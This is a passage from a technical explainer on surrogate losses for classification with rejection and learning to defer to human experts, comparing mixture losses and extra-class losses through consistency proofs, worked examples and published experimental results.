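Ni and colleagues tried to extend this to any number of classes. The classifier now has a score g_k(x) for each class k and picks the highest. The natural extension compares the true class with each of the others and adds up the results:

Σ over k≠y of φ(α[g_y(x) − g_k(x) + s(x)]) + c·ψ(−β·s(x))

With two classes, this is the loss of Cortes and colleagues. The classifier still works, since Ni and colleagues proved that the minimiser gives the most likely class the highest score, but there is a problem with the rejector.

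By Chow's rule, whether to reject depends only on the probability of the likeliest class. With two classes, that number fixes the other one: if the top probability is 0.8, the other is 0.2. With three classes, the remaining 0.2 might all belong to one class or be split evenly between two, and the correct decision is the same either way. For exponential losses and the best possible scores, however, the slope at s = 0 is

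cβ − α[(Σ√η_k)² − 1]

The sum of square roots is larger when the remaining probability is spread out. At c = 0.2, the slope for the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) is zero when β/α is 4, and the slope for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is zero when β/α is about 6.66. Both inputs are on Chow's boundary, so a correct rejector would have to switch between predicting and rejecting at both with the same β/α.

For K classes, Ni and colleagues derived one condition for each kind of mistake. The system never rejects a case it should keep if

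β/α ≥ (K−2) + 2√((K−1)(1−c)/c)

and it never keeps a case it should reject if

β/α ≤ 2√((1−c)/c)

A larger β increases the penalty for rejecting, which is why the first condition sets a minimum and the second a maximum. With K = 2 and c = 0.2, both limits are 4, so a ratio of 4 satisfies both. With K = 3, the ratio must be at least 6.66 and at most 4, which is impossible. With K = 10, the lower limit rises to 20 while the upper limit stays at 4.

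The table applies the slope formula to four inputs at c = 0.2.

| Class probabilities | Correct decision | β/α = 4 | β/α = 5.5 | β/α = 6.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Keep | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | Keep | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | Reject | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | Reject | Reject | Keep | Keep |

At a ratio of 4, the system incurs a loss of 0.2 by rejecting an input it had only a 10% chance of getting wrong. At 6.66, it answers even when its best guess has only a 50% chance of being right. A ratio in between makes both kinds of mistake. These mistakes remain at the exact minimum, with unlimited data and any function allowed, so a larger model or more examples would not correct them.

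### The experiments, and a method that avoids the problem

Ni and colleagues also analysed a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and applies Chow's rule to its estimated class probabilities. They proved that half the square of the excess rejection loss is at most the excess cross-entropy, so reducing the excess cross-entropy to zero also reduces the excess rejection loss to zero. Training does not use the rejection penalty c, so the same classifier can be used for every value of c.

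This returns to the kind of threshold that Cortes and colleagues had found too restrictive, and their objection still applies despite the proof. The proof guarantees good rejections when the cross-entropy is close to the lowest value any function could reach, but a limited model may not be able to get that close.

Ni and colleagues compared the methods on generated points in a plane from eight overlapping classes, training small neural networks on 10,000 points per class. For the joint method, they used logistic functions, for which they had proved a similar failure, and a version of the loss that multiplies the classifier's part by the rejector's. They tried two settings of β, one for each condition. The table gives the share of test points each method rejected.

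| Price c | Joint, set to prevent false rejection | Joint, set to prevent false acceptance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25.4% | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 28.8% | 17.3% |

Cross-entropy came closest to the lowest possible rejection loss at every rejection penalty, so its column is a reasonable guide to the correct share to reject. The first setting rejected too little, as the theory predicts, and rejected nothing at the two higher penalties. The second should reject too much, and it did at 0.05 and 0.4, but at 0.2 it rejected less than cross-entropy, which the theory doesn't explain.

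On five public datasets with between 4 and 26 classes, cross-entropy was the best method or close to it. On the yeast dataset, models trained with either joint loss rejected every test case even at c = 0.4, while the model trained with cross-entropy accepted some and classified 76.6% of those correctly. Inconsistency may not explain all of this. The multiplied version isn't convex, and Ni and colleagues suggest that this and the extra constant to tune made its results unstable.

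### What the proof covers

Ni and colleagues proved a general condition that a surrogate must meet, then showed that particular losses built from exponential and logistic functions fail it. They did not prove that it is impossible to train a separate classifier and rejector consistently with more than two classes, though some later papers cite the work as proof of this. In the main text they write that, "strictly speaking, it remains an open question" whether a consistent loss of this kind exists. In one less careful sentence in the appendix, they describe the intuition as being that "we cannot achieve rejection calibration" with this approach, which may be where the stronger reading comes from. Mao reports the result accurately, as a difficulty that Ni and colleagues acknowledged and left open.

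The question mattered because the main alternative, scoring rejection as one more class, can need more complicated functions. Mao and colleagues give a two-class example in which one straight line separates the cases to reject from the rest and another separates the two classes. A linear classifier and a linear rejector solve it perfectly, but no linear scores give the same decisions if rejection is an extra class.

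### A loss that depends only on the top probability

Mao and colleagues answered the open question by changing how the surrogate measures the classifier's mistakes. They considered losses of the form

ℓ(h, x, y)·e^(−αs(x)) + Ψ(c)·e^(βs(x))

where ℓ is any surrogate for the classifier's error and Ψ is an increasing function of the price. Write ℓ\*(x) for the lowest average value that ℓ can reach at x. By the same slope calculation as before, the system rejects when α·ℓ\*(x) is at least β·Ψ(c). To agree with Chow's rule at every price, the loss must satisfy

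ℓ\*(x) = (β/α)·Ψ(1 − max η_k(x))

The right-hand side contains only the top probability, so the left-hand side must depend on nothing else. The negative result rules out choices of ℓ that break this equality. The exponential loss breaks it because its lowest average is (Σ√η_k)² − 1, which depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

Mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class, satisfies it. If the model gives class k probability p_k, the average loss is 1 − Σ η_k·p_k. Its minimum is 1 − max η_k, reached when the model puts all its probability on the most likely class. The inputs (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) now both give a minimum of 0.2. With α = β and Ψ(c) = c, the system rejects exactly when 1 − max η_k is at least c, for any number of classes.

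Mao and colleagues also proved a bound, which is a stronger result than Bayes-consistency. With n classes and an excess surrogate loss of t, the excess rejection loss is at most the larger of 2n√t and nt. This bound is loose when there are many classes. With ten classes, it guarantees a rejection loss within 0.2 of the best possible only if the surrogate loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum.

This loss is hard to optimise partly because its slope is very small when the model is badly wrong. If the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.01, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is −0.99, which pushes the model strongly towards the right answer. The slope of mean absolute error is about −0.01. Training therefore makes little progress on these cases, which may be part of the reason this loss did so much worse than the two-stage method on CIFAR-100.

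They found two other losses that satisfy the equality, but one requires the class scores to add up to zero, which doesn't fit the usual output layer of a neural network, and the other isn't convex. So a consistent loss with two separate functions exists for many classes, but these three lack much of the ease of training that made the two-class version attractive.

### Choosing the expert and what the expert sees

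A related failure appears when deferral involves a second choice. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose an expert and also decide whether to buy that expert extra information, such as a laboratory test or a set of retrieved documents. The system must make both choices before it sees the information, and it aims to minimise the expert's expected error plus any fees.

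The obvious surrogate has one score for choosing the expert and one score per expert for deciding whether to buy the information. It multiplies the cost of each combination of expert and purchase decision by a smooth function of each of the two scores. Montreuil and colleagues proved that this surrogate is not Bayes-consistent with a counterexample that has two experts and a single input with known costs.

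| | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Cheapest option | Value left in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The right choice is expert A without the test. With exponential functions, A's part of the surrogate is 0.10·e^(−t) + 0.90·e^t, where t is the score for buying the test. This is lowest at t ≈ −1.1, and because t is negative, the system correctly decides not to buy A the test. But e^t is still a third at that point, so the test's high cost still counts even though the system would not buy it, and the lowest value is 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60. The lowest value for expert B is 0.40, so the system sends the case to B, which gives a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.10.

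In Ni and colleagues' example, the surrogate's decision depends on how the probability is divided among the less likely classes, while here it depends on the price of an unused option. In both cases, the correct rule depends only on the best option in a group, and a smooth function that also includes the others can change the decision.

Montreuil and colleagues fix this by estimating the expected cost of each combination separately and picking the one with the lowest estimate. In the example, the four estimates would approach 0.10, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20, and the 0.90 would not affect the other three.

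Montreuil and colleagues designed their estimation method for training data in which most of the extra information is missing, because buying every test for every past case would be too expensive. As a reference, they pick one expert working without extra information, whose errors are known for every training case. The model learns how often the reference is wrong, and how often each other combination of expert and information is wrong when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and another combination is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, that combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The system then adds each combination's fees to its error rate and compares the totals. Montreuil and colleagues proved that the decisions approach the best possible ones as the surrogate loss approaches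 its minimum.

Treating each combination as a separate class is also Bayes-consistent, but it can waste data. Suppose there are no fees and a random quarter of the training cases include the test. For the combination with the 20% error rate and with n training cases, their formulas give a variance of about 0.52/n for the reference method and at least 2.56/n for the separate-class method. The separate-class estimate varies with the number of cases that happen to include the test, even if the expert's error never changes.

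In experiments on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, the gains were much smaller. When the training data included all the extra information, the reference method had the lowest average cost at every fee level tested. At one setting for each task, its cost was 0.576 against 0.584 for the separate-class method on claims, and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud. Montreuil and colleagues measured these costs on the development data they also used to choose the reference expert and tune the loss, so the results may make the method look slightly better than it is. With a limited budget for information, buying a little for many training cases usually worked better than buying everything for a few. At the two smallest budgets for claims, however, the separate-class method had the lowest cost.

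## The 2018 mixture loss: why the combined objective is not convex

Cortes and colleagues avoided multiplying the classifier's part of the loss by the rejector's. Madras and colleagues kept the product and made both of its factors smooth. Their rejector outputs a probability π of deferring instead of a yes or no, and each training case adds

(1−π)·ℓ_h + π·ℓ_M

where ℓ_h is the classifier's loss on that case and ℓ_M is the expert's. If π is 0.25, the classifier's loss is 0.4 and the expert's is 0.8, the case adds 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When π is exactly 0 or 1 and both losses count errors, the formula is the deferral loss.

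The formula comes from mixtures of experts, an older kind of model in which several predictors each give an answer and another part of the model sets the weight of each answer. Here one predictor is a person, whom training can't change. In the original two-class version, both losses are log losses (cross-entropy), so the expert has to give a probability as well as a label.

### Training through a coin flip

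Madras and colleagues treat each deferral as a random draw that comes out as "defer" with probability π. Like an error count, the draw gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They therefore use the Concrete relaxation, which adds random noise to the rejector's score, divides the sum by a temperature setting, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose π is 0.8, a score of 1.39, and the noise lowers the score to −0.81. At a temperature of 1, the output is 0.31. At 0.1, it is 0.0003, which is almost exactly 0, or "keep". Over many draws at a low temperature, about 80% of the outputs are close to 1, as with the coin, but unlike the coin's result, each output changes smoothly with π.

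The loss is linear in the decision, so its average over coin flips is exactly the formula above. Training could therefore use π directly, and according to Mozannar and Sontag, the published code does this.

The rejector also takes the classifier's output as an input, so the rejector's gradient can flow into the classifier. The method of Madras and colleagues can block that gradient. Mozannar and Sontag describe the blocked version as a classifier that trains with ordinary cross-entropy alongside the rejector and no longer adapts to the expert. Blocking the gradient therefore removes the main advantage of joint training.

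Madras and colleagues tested the approach on real data with simulated experts. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, to predict who would reoffend, and Heritage Health, a dataset of patient records, to predict a measure of additional illness. Each simulated expert was a separate classifier with information that the main model lacked, such as the patient's primary condition. One expert was accurate and one was strongly biased. The third was inconsistent because the researchers added noise to its answers for some groups, which made it less accurate overall than the model.

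With the inconsistent expert, the model that learned to defer was more accurate at each deferral rate than one trained only to reject. The best teams also beat both the model and the expert alone. Only this one of the three comparisons shows the end-to-end model. For the other two experts, Madras and colleagues applied thresholds to a classifier after training it, so those results provide little evidence about the mixture loss.

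### Convex in each part but not in both

Take one case, fix the expert's loss at 0.5, and write a for the classifier's loss:

f(π, a) = (1−π)·a + 0.5·π

If the system keeps the case and the classifier's loss is 0, f(0, 0) = 0. If it defers the case and the classifier's loss is 1, f(1, 1) = 0.5. If f were convex, its value halfway between these points would be at most the average of the two values, 0.25. But f(0.5, 0.5) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so f is not convex.

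f is a straight line in either π or a when the other is fixed. Straight lines are convex, so convexity fails only when both change. The product −π·a bends the surface downwards when π and a rise together and upwards when one rises as the other falls, so the surface is a saddle.

Training can stop at (1, 1) because no small step from there lowers the total loss, even though the total is zero at (0, 0). The classifier's loss at (1, 1) is twice the expert's, so lowering π raises the total. Improving the classifier slightly doesn't change the total, because the classifier's loss has a weight of zero there.

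A real model computes π by passing a score through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is not convex either. The loss is therefore not convex in the rejector's score even when the classifier is fixed.

### Why the starting point matters

The slope of the mixture loss with respect to the classifier's parameters is 1−π times the slope of the classifier's own loss. A case with a 90% chance of deferral therefore has a tenth of the influence on the classifier that it would have in ordinary training, and one with a 99% chance has a hundredth. This is useful when the expert should handle the case, because training can then focus on the others. But if the rejector defers a case too early, the classifier barely learns from it and may never become accurate enough on it for the rejector to stop deferring it.

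The earlier clinic, where training one part at a time stuck at 80% accuracy, shows how this can lead to different results. Suppose that its classifier uses the rule that fits group A with probability w, and otherwise the rule that fits group B. Its error rate is then (1−w)/2 in A and w/2 in B. The doctor is only guessing in B, so let the system keep everyone there, and write π for the probability of deferring a patient in A. With error rates as the losses, the mixture loss is

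0.6·[(1−π)·(1−w)/2 + 0.05·π] + 0.4·w/2

Group A pulls w up with strength 0.3·(1−π) and group B pulls it down with strength 0.2, so the two balance when π is one third. Training also raises π while w is below 0.9 and lowers it while w is above 0.9.

| Start | What training does | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, π = 0.5 | Lowers w to 0 and raises π to 1 | 97% |
| w = 0.95, π = 0.1 | Raises w to 1 and lowers π to 0 | 80% |

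The first start leads to the best pair, and the second leads to the pair that staged training finds. Softening the decision therefore lets training reach the best pair, which it couldn't do by accepting one whole change at a time, but only from some starting points. Someone who trains the classifier alone and then switches to the mixture loss would probably begin close to the second start.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tried a loss of this form, with an added penalty for consulting the human, and found that training was often unstable. They then averaged the human's and the classifier's predictions, with weights π and 1−π, and took the loss of the combined prediction instead of averaging the two losses. They found this smoother to train. The classifier still has little effect on the loss where π is close to 1, which they present as an advantage because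 training then concentrates on the cases the classifier will decide.

Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with training the classifier first and then holding it fixed. They used images of galaxies, taking one volunteer's answer as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. Joint training lowered the total of errors and fees by 10–15% for a one-layer network and by 29% for a two-layer one.

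They also used 127 images of lymph node tissue in which pathologists working under time pressure had looked for breast cancer. Joint training cut the total by up to 20% with one layer. With two layers, it made no difference at 50 units per layer but cut the total by up to 15% at 20 units. This agrees with the earlier results on limited models.

More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the tissue images. A classifier trained alone misclassified 29% of that group, while a jointly trained one got all of it right. The jointly trained classifier made more mistakes on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training should produce this division of labour, although the first group contained only about 13 of the 127 images. The comparison used a more elaborate system that estimates the value of asking the human, trained with the same kind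 of combined loss.

### Comparing log loss with an error rate

Better optimisation would not fix everything, because even the exact minimum of the mixture loss can be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag analysed a version for any number of classes:

−(1−π)·log p_Y + π·1{M≠Y}

Here p_Y is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The classifier's part is a log loss, but the expert's part is now a 0-1 error, since most experts give only a label.

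With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it can use, the classifier does best by reporting the true class probabilities, whatever π is. Its average log loss is then the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the label is. The loss is linear in π, so the best π is 1 if the expert's error rate is below the entropy and 0 if it is above. The correct rule instead compares the expert's error rate with the classifier's error rate.

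For the X-ray with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3), the classifier is wrong 30% of the time, but its average log loss is at least about 0.61. A radiologist who is wrong on 40% of such images has a loss of 0.40, so the system defers, even though the classifier would make fewer errors. It would also defer to a radiologist who is wrong 60% of the time.

| Class probabilities | Classifier's error rate | Lowest average log loss |
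|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

The system wrongly defers to any expert whose error rate is between the values in the last two columns. In the bottom row, the log loss is above 1, so the system would defer to an expert who is always wrong. At this exact minimum, the mistake is always to defer too much, because the entropy is never lower than the classifier's error rate.

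The original two-class version still has this problem, even though it uses log loss for both the classifier and the expert. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure. The rare mistakes are penalised so heavily that the expert's average log loss is 0.69. A classifier that is right 60% of the time, and always assigns its prediction a probability of 60%, has a log loss of 0.67. The case therefore goes to the classifier, which makes four times as many errors as the expert would.

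Mozannar and Sontag point out that counting the classifier's errors directly would make the loss Bayes-consistent but leave it without a useful gradient. Mean absolute error, which fixed the rejection loss earlier, would also remove the mismatch, but it is hard to train with and would keep the product of the two parts.

### The system that never deferred

The proof predicts too much deferral, but Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR-10 produced almost none. Their simulated expert was perfect on the first k of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. They gave the expert a log loss of almost zero for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one, as if each wrong answer were a uniform guess over ten classes. They blocked the rejector's gradient, so the classifier trained on every image. The table gives the team's accuracy alongside the staged confidence comparison.

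| Classes the expert knows | Mixture loss | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.40% | 90.47% |
| 5 | 90.40% | 92.52% |
| 7 | 90.40% | 95.50% |
| 8 | 94.48% | 97.35% |
| 9 | 95.09% | 98.05% |

Up to k = 7, the system almost never deferred, and its accuracy stayed the same however much the expert knew. For k = 8 and 9, it performed best midway through training, when it deferred more than half of the images, but by the end it deferred none.

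The network eventually fitted the training images perfectly, so its log loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same. The classifier therefore looked at least as good as the expert on every training image, and the rejector was trained as if deferring brought no benefit. But the classifier was still wrong on almost 10% of new images.

In both failures the rejector compares the expert with the classifier's log loss, which can differ greatly from the classifier's chance of being wrong on a new case. For the (0.7, 0.3) X-ray, the log loss is 0.61 but the chance of error is 0.30, so the classifier looks worse than it is. The log loss is near zero on memorised images, even though the chance of error on similar new images is about 0.10, so there the classifier looks too accurate.

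This failure is why Mozannar and Sontag leaned towards Bayes-consistency. It is weak evidence for that choice, because it came from memorising a finite training set. Minimising the number of training errors would not have helped either, since a network that has memorised the images makes none. One remedy they suggest, training the classifier and the rejector on different data, addresses the memorising but not the inconsistency.

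A later test may show the opposite failure. Mozannar and colleagues trained a much smaller network on CIFAR-10 with an expert who knew five of the ten classes, and the mixture loss gave 55.0% accuracy. Deferring every image would give the same figure, since the expert is right on all images from the five known classes and a tenth of the rest. The rejector probably sent everything to the expert at the start, because an untrained ten-class network has a log loss of about 2.3, while this expert's error rate is 0.45. The small factor 1−π would then have kept the classifier from learning.

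### Why it can still find a perfect pair

Mozannar and Sontag also proved that the mixture loss is realizable-consistent for any class of models closed under scaling. A class is closed under scaling if multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number gives another model in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks.

Suppose the class contains a classifier and a rejector that together make no errors. Multiplying all their scores by a growing number u leaves their decisions unchanged but makes them more confident. On kept cases, the probability of deferring, π, approaches 0 and the classifier is right, so its log loss also approaches 0. On deferred cases, π approaches 1 and the expert is right, so the expert's term adds nothing to the loss.

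The classifier may be wrong on the deferred cases, and scaling makes it more confidently wrong. If its score for the wrong one of two classes is ahead by u, and the rejector's score for deferring is ahead by the same amount, the classifier's log loss grows roughly in proportion to u while its weight, 1−π, shrinks exponentially. Their product is about 0.35 at u = 1, 0.03 at u = 5 and 0.0005 at u = 10.

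The mixture loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero. Every error by the team adds at least 0.35 to the loss, because a kept mistake has a weight of at least one half and a log loss of at least 0.69, and a deferred mistake adds at least one half. A pair whose average loss is close to zero must therefore make almost no errors. The argument fails for the (0.7, 0.3) X-ray because becoming more confident only increases the log loss of a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time.

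Mozannar and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On simulated data where a perfect linear pair existed, the mixture loss reached 99.2%, the highest of the seven methods they compared. When they added noise so that no perfect pair existed, it fell to 77.4%, while the best method reached 87.9%. The first result also shows that gradient descent sometimes gets close to the best pair, without any guarantee that it will.

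Other researchers have changed the formula without removing all of its problems. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that a later mixture loss by Hemmer and colleagues, which combines the predictions before taking the logarithm, is also inconsistent. Mozannar and colleagues proposed another non-convex loss that avoids weighing a log loss against an error rate. The losses in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) have guarantees both when a perfect pair exists and when none does.

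## Treating deferral as an extra class: a convex and consistent loss

The mixture loss is not convex because it multiplies a term for the classifier by a term for the rejector. Mozannar and Sontag removed the product by merging the two decisions into one. With K possible labels, their system chooses among K+1 actions, which are the K labels and deferral.

### One choice among K+1 actions

Every action has a cost on every training case. If only errors matter, the true label costs 0 and any other label costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert was right and 1 if the expert was wrong. For an X-ray that shows pneumonia, with three possible labels, the costs are:

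| | Healthy | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Radiologist wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The deferral loss is the average cost of the chosen actions. Learning to choose the action with the lowest cost from examples like these is an older problem called cost-sensitive learning, so a good loss for that problem is also good for deferral.

The model gives each action i a score g_i(x), and the system takes the action with the highest score. For training, the softmax formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, q_i = e^(g_i) / Σ e^(g_k), where the sum covers all K+1 actions. If c(i) is the cost of action i, Mozannar and Sontag's loss for one case is

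−Σ (max_j c(j) − c(i))·log q_i

Each action's weight is the amount by which it is cheaper than the most expensive one. In the table, the weight is 1 for pneumonia, 1 for deferring if the radiologist was right, and 0 for everything else. The loss therefore becomes

−log q_Y − 1{M=Y}·log q_defer

If the expert was wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one extra class. If the expert was right, predicting the true label and deferring both count as correct, and the loss is lowest when each gets half the probability. The formula uses only whether the expert was right, so the training data doesn't need to include which wrong answer the expert gave.

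Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a derivation that shows where the product went. Write a for the chosen action. The deferral loss on one case is exactly

1{a≠Y} + 1{M=Y}·1{a≠defer} − 1{M=Y}

When the expert is right, this is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the system defers, as it should be, and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if the system gives a wrong label. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it can be dropped in training. The other two terms are ordinary error counts for a problem with K+1 classes, and replacing each count with cross-entropy gives Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

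To use this loss, a programmer only has to add one output to an existing network and change the loss function. Mou and colleagues still took this loss as their starting point in 2026.

### Convex in the scores, but not in a network's weights

Each term of the loss contains −log q_i, which equals log(Σ e^(g_k)) − g_i. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting g_i, which is linear. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex if no weight is negative, so the general formula subtracts each cost from the largest one to keep the weights nonnegative.

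The loss is convex in the scores, so, like ordinary cross-entropy, it is convex in the weights of a linear model. It isn't convex in the weights of a neural network, because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. The mixture loss isn't convex even in the scores.

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is also an upper bound on the team's error. Whenever the team makes an error, some other action scores at least as high as the true label, so q_Y is at most one half and −log₂ q_Y is at least 1. The bound is loose because the loss is at least 2 on every case the expert gets right, even if the team makes no error.

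### What the minimum looks like

Fix one input x and average over the labels and expert answers that can occur with it. With η_k(x) for the probability of label k and α(x) for the expert's chance of being right, the average loss is

−Σ η_k(x)·log q_k − α(x)·log q_defer

The weights in this formula add up to 1 + α(x). The slope with respect to an action's score is (1 + α(x))·q_i minus that action's weight. Setting every slope to zero gives

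q_k = η_k(x) / (1 + α(x))  and  q_defer = α(x) / (1 + α(x))

All the shares have the same denominator, so the highest score goes to the most probable class, or to deferral if the expert's accuracy is higher than that class's probability. This is the best rule given at the start, so the loss is Bayes-consistent. The table shows this for the X-ray with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3).

| Radiologist's accuracy | First class | Second class | Defer | Decision |
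|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0.444 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | Keep |

Both decisions are correct, whereas the mixture loss would defer to both radiologists. A share of 0.444 corresponds to an 80% probability of being right, so reading the shares themselves as probabilities of being right is misleading.

The same loss also covers rejection with a fixed penalty c. The weight on rejecting becomes 1−c, and the system rejects when the most likely class has probability at most 1−c, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Mozannar and Sontag present this as solving the problem that Ni and colleagues left open. Their loss is consistent for many classes, but it has no separate rejector, so it did not resolve whether a loss with separate classifier and rejector functions could be consistent.

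They also adapted the two-class loss of Cortes and colleagues for deferral to an expert. The adapted loss is consistent only if one of its constants varies across inputs with the expert's error rate, which is one of the things the system has to learn.

Consistency concerns the exact minimum, but training only gets near it. Charusaie and colleagues proved that, for this loss, the square of the excess deferral loss is at most 16K times the excess surrogate loss, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, guaranteeing a team error within 0.1 of the best possible requires a surrogate loss within about 0.00006 of its minimum. Mao and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of classes and only requires the surrogate loss to be within 0.00125 of its minimum. Because of the square, halving the excess error guaranteed by Charusaie and colleagues' bound takes about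 sixteen times as much data, compared with about four times for a method that could minimise the error count directly.

### Other costs and other base losses

The general formula also covers fees, such as the earlier 0.15 for consulting the radiologist who is 80% accurate. The expected costs are 0.3 and 0.7 for the two labels and 0.35 for deferring. The largest cost is 1 when the radiologist is right and 1.15 when the radiologist is wrong, for an average of 1.03. Subtracting the expected costs from 1.03 gives weights of 0.73, 0.33 and 0.68. The first label has the largest weight, so the system correctly keeps the image.

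Charusaie and colleagues proved that any loss that is consistent for ordinary multiclass classification, such as a squared loss, can replace cross-entropy, and the result is consistent for deferral. Mao and colleagues extended the construction to several experts, with one extra class for each expert and any bounded cost. They tested it with larger and smaller networks as the experts. On CIFAR-10, team accuracy rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. They didn't compare it with another deferral loss there, so the result mainly shows that more experts helped.

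### The simulation, and a weight that breaks the guarantee

Mozannar and Sontag added an adjustable weight to their loss. They call it α, but it is a fixed number and has nothing to do with the expert's accuracy α(x). It multiplies −log q_Y on the cases the expert gets right and leaves the other cases alone:

−(α·1{M=Y} + 1{M≠Y})·log q_Y − 1{M=Y}·log q_defer

With α = 1 this is the original loss. With α = 0 the model no longer has to learn the labels of cases the expert gets right. Training is then ordinary classification in which the label is "defer" wherever the expert was right and the true label everywhere else.

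They used this loss in the 200 simulated trials mentioned earlier. For each trial, they randomly drew the sizes of two groups of cases, and the centres and spreads of the healthy and sick cases in each group, in ten dimensions. The expert used the best straight boundary for one of the groups. Each method trained linear models on 1,000 cases and was tested on 1,000 new ones.

| Method compared with the extra-class loss at α = 0 | Average gain in team accuracy | 95% interval |
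|---|---|---|
| Staged confidence comparison | 6.39 points | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| Mixture loss | 2.01 points | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Training that is told the groups | 0.22 points | −1.71 to 2.15 |

The method in the last row fits its classifier only to the group the expert doesn't know and trains its rejector on the true group labels. The extra-class loss matched it without that information, which is a strong result, but only with α = 0. With α at 0.5 or 1, it did no better than the confidence comparison. The gain of 6.39 points therefore came from a version of the loss that the consistency proof does not cover, while the version it covers showed no gain. The table also reports the best result from three values of α, which somewhat favours the method.

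Mozannar and Sontag's explanation is that a linear model can't both fit the labels and adapt to the expert. With α = 1, the loss includes the term −log q_Y for every training case, even those the system will defer. In the clinic where a doctor is good at group A, this term still pushes the classifier to fit group A. Setting α = 0 removes that pressure wherever the doctor is right.

The price is that the minimum moves. For the (0.7, 0.3) X-ray and a radiologist who is right 60% of the time whichever class is true, the ideal shares are:

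| α | First class | Second class | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.46 | Defer |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 | Defer |

The classifier would be right 70% of the time, so keeping the image is correct. With α = 0, the system would defer even to a radiologist who is right only 42% of the time. It can also choose the wrong label on a case it keeps. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert recognises 40% of cases in the first class and none in the second. The weights are then 0.36 for the first class, 0.40 for the second and 0.24 for deferral, so the system chooses the second class even though it is less likely.

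Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge in an appendix that the loss is not consistent when α differs from 1. They tune α on held-out data and warn that it has a sizable effect on the results. To save computing time, they suggest training with α = 1 on most of the data, then trying other values in a short second round on the rest.

### Why a guarantee over all functions says little about linear models

The consistency proof relies on choosing the best scores for each input separately. A linear model cannot do that, because changing a weight changes its scores for other inputs too. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows how severe this problem can be in ordinary classification, using an example with a single input feature.

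Here is their example with figures filled in. Each patient has a single test result x.

| Test result | Diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Sick | 45% |
| −0.01 | Healthy | 45% |
| −1 | Sick | 5% |
| 1 | Healthy | 5% |

Predicting "sick" whenever x is above zero is wrong for 10% of patients. We then train a linear score w·x with cross-entropy, where a positive score means "sick". Starting from w = 0, the common patients push w up in proportion to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the rare ones push it down in proportion to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Training settles at w ≈ −3, so the model predicts "sick" when x is below zero and is wrong for 90% of patients.

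Cross-entropy is Bayes-consistent, and a model that could choose its score separately at each of the four test results would diagnose everyone correctly. The linear model fails even when it has unlimited data and exactly minimises a convex loss. Ben-David and colleagues built such an example for every convex loss, which proves the earlier claim that the error rate can be arbitrarily high.

The extra-class loss has the same problem. If the expert is wrong about every patient, the second term disappears, leaving only the cross-entropy of this example, and the model learns never to defer.

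The common patients in the example are very close to the boundary, and linear models are safer when most cases are far from it. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some linear rule classifies all but a share ν of them correctly, each at a distance of at least 1/B from the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that training with the hinge loss and a matching limit on the size of the weights then gives an error of at most (B+1)·ν. With ν = 0.02 and a distance of 0.25, the bound is 10%. No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of about two. In the patient example, B is 100 and ν is 0.1, so the bound is above 1 and is uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

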